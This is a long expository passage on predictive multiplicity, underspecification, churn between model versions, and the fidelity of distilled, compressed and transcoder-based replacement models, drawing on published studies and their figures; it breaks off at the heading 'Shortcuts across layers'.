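Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer for every person and still estimate different risks. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023), two models have the same decision boundary, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A doctor or lender who uses the risk estimate itself could treat that person very differently depending on the model.

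For each person, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set would assign. They do this by training the best model they can while forcing its estimate for that person up or down to a series of target values, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. They keep the models that stay within the tolerance. A user then decides how large a change counts as a conflict. With a tolerance of 1% and a threshold of 20 percentage points, three of their datasets gave these results:

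| Risk being estimated | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnea data are an extreme version of the ten-question example. Almost every patient's estimate could move by at least 20 points, but no single replacement would move more than 1.2% of the estimates that far. It would take at least 80 different replacements to move the estimates of all the ambiguous patients by that much.

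In artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found more ambiguity when the two classes overlapped more. Ambiguity was also more common for unusual examples near the boundary between the classes, and for members of a minority group whose data followed a different pattern from the majority's. When they predicted rearrest, 98% of Hispanic people had ambiguous estimates, compared with 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans. For yes-or-no predictions of violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues had instead found more ambiguity for African Americans (73%) than for white people (37%). The group whose predictions depend most on the choice of model can therefore vary with the task and the measure.

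### From possible conflict to actual change

A developer planning an update needs to know which predictions will change, and the Rashomon set helps only if disagreements among its models resemble the changes a real update makes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* tests whether they do on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. The researchers trained each network repeatedly on the same data and flagged every test example on which the runs disagreed. They then simulated an update by training an original model on part of the data and a replacement on all of it.

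The flagged examples accounted for 73% to 91% of the predictions that changed when the original model was trained on 95% of the data, and 44% to 68% when it was trained on only half. This is far better than chance, because the flags covered only 2% to 14% of the test examples.

A flag was a less reliable sign that a prediction would change. The paper's averages imply that between about a quarter and three quarters of the flagged predictions changed, depending on the dataset, the network and the size of the update. (The figures for one mortgage network can't all be right, because they imply that more flagged predictions changed than existed.) The simulated updates were also mild, because the replacement's training data included all of the original's. An update that adds new features or data from a different period could change many predictions that every earlier run agreed on.

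The medical study by Lockfisch and colleagues, which covered five imaging tasks and four network designs, also shows that a set of networks can disagree on many more inputs than would change if one network replaced another. For one design, the 50 networks were not unanimous on half of the breast ultrasounds, but two of them drawn at random disagreed on only 10.6%, or about 17 of the 156 test images. For the most stable combination of task and design, which classified blood cells, the figures were 1.2% and 0.4%.

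Whether all 50 networks belong in one Rashomon set depends on how strictly the researchers compare them. They treated two networks as equally accurate if the confidence intervals around their accuracies overlapped. With only 156 ultrasounds, this rule is very lenient. The best network of that design had an error rate of 7.1%, and another with a rate of almost 17.9% would still have counted as equally accurate.

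McNemar's test is stricter because it considers only the images that exactly one of two networks gets right. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best of the 50 on the test images. The best network probably owes part of its score to luck, so this comparison may exaggerate the real differences. The share rose to 67% when the comparison was with the first network the researchers had tuned.

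Better accuracy reduced the conflicts. On ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all the networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, this share hardly changed. The networks could still agree on a wrong answer, and on chest X-rays they consistently made some of the same mistakes.

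### Why a large set makes a simple model more likely

Having many good models can also be an advantage, because some of them may be simple enough for a person to read. Semenova and colleagues formalize this idea in a theorem about two classes of models, a complex one and a simpler one inside it. Large combinations of decision trees and single short trees are a typical pair.

The theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that their outputs differ little on average. It also assumes that a small change in outputs causes only a small change in loss. Under these assumptions, the simple model is nearly as good as the complex one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several good models that are far apart, the simple models close to them must differ from one another. A larger set therefore contains more models that are both simple and accurate.

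Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are near-optimal. A random draw of 526 models would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one near-optimal model. Simple models are not a random draw from the complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues call this random-draw version artificial. They also concede that most of the theorem's conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard learning methods on the same data. If all reach similar accuracy, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

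*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that large Rashomon sets are common where outcomes are partly random. Noise makes complex models more likely to fit accidents in the training data and do badly on new data. Developers who notice this switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share tends to be near-optimal. The researchers found this relationship in 19 datasets, using decision trees and linear models of different complexity.

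The loan data that Rudin and colleagues used are an example of such a problem. An eight-layer neural network was 72.2% accurate, and the interpretable additive model was 73.8%. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds. The organisers of the competition that released the data had believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it.

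Breiman held the opposite view, that simplicity and accuracy conflict. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. On a letter-recognition task, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test examples and the forest 3.4%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 algorithm that builds a tree by rules of thumb and does not search for the best one. Newer algorithms can find small trees that are much more accurate.

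Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, mostly with tabular data, such as predicting loan defaults or rearrests. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where chance rarely affects the correct answer. Breiman's results partly fit this distinction. Diabetes is much harder to predict with certainty than a letter is to recognise, and on the diabetes data the tree's error rate was 25.3%, close to the forest's 24.2%.

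### What the argument leaves open

The argument supports the claim that, on many noisy problems, some simple model probably predicts outcomes about as well on average as a complex one. It does not establish that the two models make the same predictions for individual inputs. The accuracies of the neural network and the additive model for loans are consistent with the two disagreeing on anywhere from 1.6% to 54% of applicants. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but it also means that model could disagree with the original on more inputs.

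The theorem assumes that every good complex model, including the original, has a simple model close to it. If this held for a very small distance, the original would have a simple near-copy. But finding that simple models are accurate does not show that the assumption holds.

Rudin and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between simplicity and agreement when the goal is to imitate an existing model. Loan defaults are partly random, so many different models tie for the best accuracy in predicting them, and some of those models are simple. A network's outputs contain no such randomness. A more complex imitation could avoid each mismatch, so few models tie for the closest match, and perhaps none of them is simple.

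Algorithms can now list every near-optimal model in some simple classes, such as short decision trees. A developer could search such a list for the tree that agrees with the original most often, but the size of the list does not determine how often that tree will agree.

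## Underspecification: models that agree on the test set and differ elsewhere

Which simple model agrees with the original most often may depend on the inputs used to measure agreement. Suppose two lending models disagree on 2% of applicants aged 30 or over and on 40% of younger ones. If 5% of the test set is under 30, churn is 3.9%. If the bank then starts advertising to students and half its applicants are under 30, churn rises to 21%, although neither model has changed.

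*Rashomon Alignment* (2026) points out that the agreement between two fixed models can change by an arbitrary amount when the mix of inputs shifts. The paper also defines a measure that avoids this by weighting every possible combination of features equally. But many of those combinations match no real person, so a bank would learn little from it about its own applicants.

### Same training, same score, different behaviour

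*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because the scores are so close, arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which model the developer gets. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on other inputs.

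One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* that the person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, so we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. A β of 1.3 with a *D* of 1 day gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a *D* of 20 days. Both pairs of values fit the early counts almost equally well, but at the peak, about 3% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 58% with the second.

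D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data lead models to learn the wrong rule. For example, one network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the label, so any model with the best possible score would use them, and retraining with another seed would not remove the fault. When a training procedure is underspecified, a good rule and a bad one can get the same score, so two identically trained models can have different faults.

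### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues look for such differences with stress tests, which check a model's outputs on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. Some compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a new source, such as a different camera. Still others alter an input in a way that should not change the output and check whether it does.

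In one case, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then tested the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
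| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |

Accuracy varied across the copies about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. Choosing the copy with the best standard test score would not have helped, because that score showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the distorted images.

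The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Average churn between two copies was 50.9% on ObjectNet, compared with 24.5% on ImageNet images from the same classes. This is weaker evidence that the copies had learned different rules than the spread in accuracy on pixelated images, because models that make more errors have more chances to disagree. Churn was about two thirds of the error rate on both ObjectNet and the full ImageNet test set. If all the copies had been equally good at recognising pixelated images, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation in accuracy of at most about 0.2 points on a test of 50,000 images.

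The researchers also altered inputs to a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed some decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test, so the networks did not need to rely on it to perform well there.

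### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 standard test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any given pair of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

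The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on the training data, but it fails when the words change roles. The table covers pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

| Kind of pair | Example where the first sentence does not imply the second | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest |
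|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse called the pilot. / The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase after the subject | The nurse near the pilot called the guard. / The guard called the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | The nurse was called by the pilot. / The nurse called the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS has only two answers, "implies" and "does not imply", so the copies that scored 0% and 66% on swapped sentences must have disagreed on at least 66% of them. The average churn between copies on the standard test was 6.9%. These two copies had the lowest and highest scores of the 100, and most pairs would differ less.

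Nearly all the copies gave the same wrong answer on passive sentences, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. Something the copies shared, such as the training data or pretrained weights, probably caused it.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that used the shortcut and those that used sentence structure had weights in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

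D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They pretrained it five times and trained 20 copies from each pretrained model. The rank correlation between the standard score and the HANS score was only 0.07, so the standard score gave almost no help in finding copies that avoided the shortcuts.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer system, a language model adapted to transcribe speech. Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

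### A compressed copy on unfamiliar questions

A compressed copy starts from the original's weights, so it is less likely than a retrained model to follow a different rule. But it can still agree with the original less often on unfamiliar inputs. Khan and Tiwari tested their compressed decision models on three groups of items. The first group, the familiar items, had new texts with the same kinds of questions and answer options as the training data. The second had answer options that were not in the training data, and the third came from public tests of science, general knowledge and common sense.

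| Change to the model | Churn on 1,221 familiar items | Churn on 273 items with new options | Churn on 800 public test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers (fp16) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 16-bit numbers (bf16, which keeps fewer digits) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit rounding | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit rounding | 4.3% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Six of 28 layers deleted | 0.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% |

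Narrow margins probably explain much of the increase. The original model's median margin, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, was 5.7 on familiar items, 4.9 on items with new options, and 0.7 on the public questions. Churn was higher on the items with new options than on familiar items in at most 17 of 35 compression settings. A developer can measure these margins on unlabelled inputs before compressing the model.

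The 4-bit copy changed 171 of the 800 answers on the public questions, but most of these changes would not have shown up in its accuracy. Of the changed answers, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

Training a smaller model to imitate the original did not close the gap either. Khan and Tiwari deleted 12 layers and retrained the rest on the original's output probabilities for familiar kinds of items. Churn fell from 44.0% to 8.6% on familiar items, but only from 62.5% to 45.0% on the public questions.

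The study breaks these results down by item type for only one architecture. A language model wrote and labelled the familiar items, and real messages may be longer and messier. The public questions are an extreme test because they used a format the model being tested had never seen. It got only 37% of them right, when guessing would score about 25%. A new group of real users might cause a much smaller increase in churn.

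### When two models agree on the whole test set

Predictive multiplicity means that models give conflicting predictions for particular inputs, while underspecification is a property of the training procedure and its test. Conflicting predictions on the test set are one sign of underspecification, but a procedure can be underspecified even when its models agree on every test input.

Suppose two genetic variants always occur together in the people in the training and test sets. One model predicts disease from the first variant, and another gives the same weight to the second. The models agree on every person in the test set, so comparing them there would reveal no predictive multiplicity. But in a population where many people carry only one of the variants, the models would give those people conflicting predictions.

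D'Amour and colleagues studied a less extreme version with real data. They used genetic records from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to build 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye. Some genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model needs only one from each cluster, and the researchers varied which one each model used. The models performed similarly on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

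### When agreement carries over

Agreement on familiar inputs can nevertheless be a good guide to agreement elsewhere. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on familiar images and on images from a changed source. They measured how often each pair of networks agreed on both sets and found that the results often followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new inputs) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar inputs) + *b*

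Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. For images with added fog, *a* was 0.87 and *b* was −0.24. Two networks that agreed on 95% of the ordinary images would agree on about 88% of the foggy ones, so churn would rise from 5% to about 12%.

The line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement (on the converted scale) for six of the eight changes the paper highlights. Accuracy followed almost the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate accuracy on the new inputs. Where the relation held, these estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset.

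Baek and colleagues do not claim that the relation always holds. It broke down on tissue images from different hospitals, where the line explained only 23% of the variation, and on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where it explained 42%. In these two cases, accuracy on familiar images also predicted accuracy on new ones less well. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement did not follow the same line as accuracy.

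Whether agreement between models tracks their accuracy on new inputs also depends on how the models came to differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lightly trains many copies of a pretrained model and varies one source of randomness at a time. Only copies with different starting weights in the last layer reliably showed the same linear relationship between familiar and new inputs for agreement as for accuracy. Copies that saw the examples in a different order, or saw different subsets of them, agreed almost as often on new inputs as on familiar ones even though their accuracy fell, so they must have shared many of their new mistakes.

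*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) gives another reason why models share mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading cue, their errors are no longer independent and they agree more often. High agreement on new inputs can therefore support a claim that a copy mimics its original, but it is weak evidence that either model is right.

The line is consistent with the results on ImageNet and BERT because it describes a trend across networks with a wide range of accuracies, and networks with the same standard score can still lie at different distances from it. Fitting the line requires running models on the new inputs, and a developer who has the original, the replacement and a sample of those inputs can count how often the two models disagree.

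### What a claim of agreement has to specify

Anyone who claims that a replacement agrees with the original has to say which inputs were used to measure the agreement. Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit copy agrees with the original on 95.7% of new items of the kinds used in training, but on 78.6% of the public questions. A useful claim would include both figures and the source of each set of inputs. If a developer knows that the model will serve several groups of people, or receive images from several cameras, the claim should include a figure for each.

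Such checks can take little work because measuring churn requires no labels. Khan and Tiwari note that if 300 fresh inputs produce no changed decisions, a developer can be about 95% confident that churn is below 1%. If churn were 1%, the chance of 300 matches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The calculation assumes that the 300 inputs are a random sample of the ones the model will receive, so a hospital that buys a new scanner would need a new sample.

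## Fidelity: how closely interpretable replacements match the original network

A researcher who builds an interpretable replacement to explain a network wants the two to agree on every input, including those the network gets wrong. The usual measure of this agreement is fidelity, which for a classifier equals 1 minus churn.

### Copying the network and predicting the truth

One of the oldest ways to build such a substitute is to extract a decision tree from a trained network. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method for this in 1995. It runs the network on many inputs, including invented ones, and grows a tree that predicts the class the network chooses for each. They scored a tree by how often its predictions matched the network's on new examples.

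High fidelity does not imply high accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose a network is right on 60% of test inputs and a tree agrees with it on 95%. The tree copies the network closely, but it can be at most 65% accurate. Another tree, trained on the correct labels, can be as accurate as the network but agree with it much less often than the first tree does, which would make it a poor guide to the network's behavior.

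Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the difference on models that predict a number. Exact matches are rare there, so the paper uses R², the share of the variation in a target that a model's predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. On data about medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh compared a neural network with two linear models:

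| Model | R² against the network's predictions | R² against the real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the network's predictions | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | not reported | 0.78 |

The linear imitation closely matches the network's predictions but predicts real costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to those costs. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same inputs, the difference between their predictions equals a linear fit to the network's errors. The imitation must therefore reproduce a systematic error in the network, such as underestimating costs for one group of patients.

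A replacement can also match the network equally well on two groups of inputs, yet be less accurate than the network on one and more accurate on the other. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear model to imitate it. The linear model's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that income range and among the richest 10%. Its typical error was larger than the network's in the middle range (0.72 against 0.52) but smaller among the richest (0.84 against 0.93), because the network did badly there. For the poorest 10%, the linear model's R² against the network fell to 0.29.

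### Students that could match their teacher but don't

A tree or a linear model may disagree with a network simply because it is too simple to copy it. Distillation allows a cleaner test, because the network that learns (the student) can have the same design as the network it imitates (the teacher). The teacher assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the student trains to reproduce them by minimizing

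loss = −(the sum of teacher's probability × log of student's probability over all answers)

This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Researchers often divide both networks' raw scores by a temperature before applying softmax, so that the loss depends more on how the teacher scores unlikely answers. At a temperature of 4, for example, probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% become 33%, 26%, 20% and 20%.

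In an easy first case, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*) trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which made it about 85% accurate. They then trained a student network with the same architecture to imitate this teacher on far more images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

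The method worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 56-layer student network agreed with a teacher of the same design on less than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added many artificial images to the training set. In another experiment, where the teacher was an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

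Closer matching sometimes lowered accuracy. When a single 56-layer teacher trained a student with the same architecture on few extra images, the student was more accurate than the teacher. Using more images raised agreement and lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's. Perfect distillation would have removed the gain, because a student can be more accurate than its teacher only if they disagree on some inputs. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than a single network, closer matching came with slightly higher accuracy.

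Stanton and colleagues found that the mismatch arose mainly because training stopped short of a good solution. On CIFAR-100, a 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the *training* images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The student's size was not the main cause, since students with the same architecture as their teachers also failed to match them, and doubling a student's depth added only 2 to 3 points of agreement. Showing the student more or different images helped only a little.

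A perfect solution existed, because the student could have had the teacher's own weights. To test how close to those weights the student had to start to match the teacher, the researchers started it from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mix or less, the student settled on a different solution that often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the same random weights as the teacher made no difference to agreement on test images, which was about 77% either way.

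### How much agreement comes from both models being good

Two good models often agree even if neither has learned from the other, so 86% agreement doesn't necessarily mean that one closely copies the other. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. Those accuracies alone mean that the first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Judged by fidelity alone, the second model would look like a better copy of the third than the first would, although neither is a copy.

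To correct for this, they trained a second student in exactly the same way but from a different teacher, and compared how often each student agreed with the first teacher. If the second student agrees just as often, the first student's agreement comes from being a good classifier and is weak evidence that it learned that particular teacher's behaviour. In many cases, the second student agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as the first student did.

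Another baseline is how often separately trained networks agree. Stanton and colleagues distilled one ImageNet classifier into another of the same design. The teacher was 74.8% accurate and the student 75.3%, and they agreed on 85.5% of images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers separately, without imitation. These were 76% accurate and agreed on 84.8% of images. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently, but it suggests that imitation added little agreement beyond what two separate training runs would have had.

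### When closer matching comes with higher accuracy

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, studied students that see less data than their teacher. For each amount of data, they trained one student on the correct labels and another on the teacher's probabilities. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Student's data, as a share of the teacher's | Accuracy, trained on labels | Accuracy, trained on the teacher's probabilities |
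|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Distillation helped far more when data was scarce. Across several datasets and different amounts of data, larger gains in accuracy came with larger gains in agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion and argue that most of the benefit of distillation comes with closer agreement, although agreement never reached 100%.

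This relationship is partly arithmetic, because the two models' accuracies limit how often they can agree. A teacher on CIFAR-100 would be about 74% accurate, so a student at 35.4% could agree with it on at most 61% of images, while a student at 60.8% could agree on up to 86%. Any training method that raised accuracy that much would probably raise agreement too. Comparison with a student of an independent teacher, trained on the same small sample, would help separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of learning from this particular teacher.

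The two studies are compatible. A teacher trained on fifty times as much data is right far more often than the student would be alone, so the student mostly copies correct answers. When both have the same data and design, the student has little to gain from copying, and a closer match also reproduces more of the teacher's mistakes.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights as students. On most tasks, they found no significant correlation between a student's performance and how often it gave its teacher's answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the correlation was −0.63.

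That figure is hard to interpret. The paper calls the quantity "student performance", but another of its tables uses the same label for a number that falls as students get larger, which the text describes as the improvement from distillation. If the label means improvement here too, the students that improved most agreed with their teacher least. This could be because weak students have the most to gain and still make more errors after distillation.

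Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written solutions of students and teachers, using a score based on shared sequences of words. This score had almost no correlation with performance on most tasks, including GSM8K, the set of school math problems, where it was 0.01. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, ranked the models almost identically, so differences in wording alone probably don't explain the result. Students could improve without learning to reason like their teachers, at least judging by their written steps.

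### Replacing the inside of a language model

Distillation produces another network that is no easier to interpret than the first. Researchers who want to understand a language model have tried replacing only some of its parts with interpretable ones. Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position. An MLP's units, called neurons, often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

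A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It has many more units, called features, than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a word for a city. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output in that layer and every later one.

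To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the inputs and outputs of each MLP. The transcoder learns to predict the outputs from the inputs. Its loss is the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

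They then build two models from it. The first, the replacement model, uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output. Attention runs as usual on what the replaced layers produce, so an error in an early layer changes the input to later layers, and errors can build up.

The second, the local replacement model, works for only one prompt. For each MLP output, the researchers calculate the difference between the original's value and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine which positions each position draws on, and each layer's scaling factors at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features capture what the model does.

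### Match rates of 50% and 98.7%

The often-cited match rate of about 50% belongs to the first kind of replacement. Ameisen and colleagues compared the most probable next token of the 18-layer model with that of its replacement. They used varied text but, to leave out trivial cases, kept only places where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Since the original was right in every case they kept, each mismatch was a negative flip, and the replacement's accuracy was the same as the match rate, about 50%.

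This is a demanding test, because answers given with low confidence tend to have narrow margins. Including the easy tokens would probably raise the figure. The 50% does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model for which Anthropic also trained transcoders. The largest Haiku transcoder had a relative reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a match of 98.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. The paper studies how a model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, and answers questions from what it has stored.

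| | 50% match | 98.7% match |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18-layer language model | Qwen-3 0.6B |
| Transcoder | cross-layer | a separate one for each layer |
| Test inputs | varied text, where the original is right with under 80% confidence | 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks |
| Token compared | the next token in the text | the first token of the answer, after a fixed opening |
| Error terms added back | no | not stated |

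A 98.7% match rate on 150 prompts is 148 matches. On the same test, a larger version of Qwen-3 matched on 146 prompts (97.3%), so the two sizes differ by only two prompts. The tasks are also narrow. One allows only four answers, and the model may strongly prefer one of the four. Khan and Tiwari's study of compressed decision models found that agreement can be far higher when margins are wide.

The missing detail about error terms could matter more than any of this. Mao and colleagues add the error terms back and freeze attention when they trace how features interact. If they also did this when measuring the match, the replacement would agree almost perfectly with the original by construction, apart from rounding. Finding out which kind of transcoder is the better substitute would require running both on the same model and text, without error terms.

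### Two measures that rank replacements differently

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output, but a user of the replacement model cares about the final answer. These goals can conflict because later layers may not use much of what the MLP produces. Suppose an MLP outputs the numbers 10 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A replacement that outputs 10 and 0 has a squared error of 1, about 1% of the output's squared magnitude, but loses the only number that later layers use. A replacement that outputs 5 and 1 has a squared error of 25 but changes nothing downstream.

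Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found such a conflict in real models. They compared transcoders with a simpler substitute, which keeps the original MLP but sets all except its most active neurons to zero, then adjusts the result with a trained linear correction. Their experiments kept 32 to 128 neurons per layer.

The transcoders had much lower reconstruction error than these pruned MLPs, but the pruned MLPs gave final probabilities closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Adding more trained corrections to the pruned MLPs lowered their reconstruction error without lowering KL divergence any further. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce does not affect the model's behaviour.

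The comparison slightly favored the pruned MLPs, because their corrections were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while the transcoders were used without further training. A short round of similar training for the transcoders might have narrowed or closed the gap. Still, the result shows that low reconstruction error is not enough to rank one replacement above another.

They also found that the features a transcoder learns can depend on its random seed. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed and looked for features with a close match in the other run. About 30% of features had a match when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only roughly 2% (about 22,000) did when they had a million. In most of these transcoders, more than half of the matched features corresponded to single neurons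 in the original MLP. The unmatched features may still be meaningful, but two equally good transcoders could lead researchers to describe the same layer differently.

### The same answer for different reasons

Many researchers can't inspect the internals of the model they want to understand, because its developer only lets them send it text. They sometimes study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. None was trained to copy another, so substituting one for another is a weaker form of replacement than distillation.

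They gave each model 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured one answer as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. To find which sentences an answer depends on, they then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much this number changed.

The similarity between two models was measured as the share of variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's could account for. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the passage. The closest pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, scored 0.956 for the answers and 0.826 for the effects of deletion.

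Some of the agreement on answers comes simply from both models being right. When two models both get most questions right, their numbers form one cluster for "yes" and another for "no", and the distance between the clusters produces a high correlation even if the models have little in common within each one. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model and GPT-4o, the shared variation was 0.66 over all questions, but among questions with the same correct answer it fell to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other. Removing this effect narrowed the gap between answers and deletions, and could even reverse it on questions that both models answered correctly.

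Similar attention patterns in two models were also a poor guide to which sentences change their answers. The open models distributed their attention over the passage in much the same way, with a median shared variation of 0.90, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how another model responded to deletions.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar check inside a single model. They call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it responds to internal changes as the original does. They altered feature activity in the local replacement model, made the corresponding change in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers. Comparing the models' unaltered outputs could not have revealed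 these differences, because those outputs were identical.

### Shortcuts across layers

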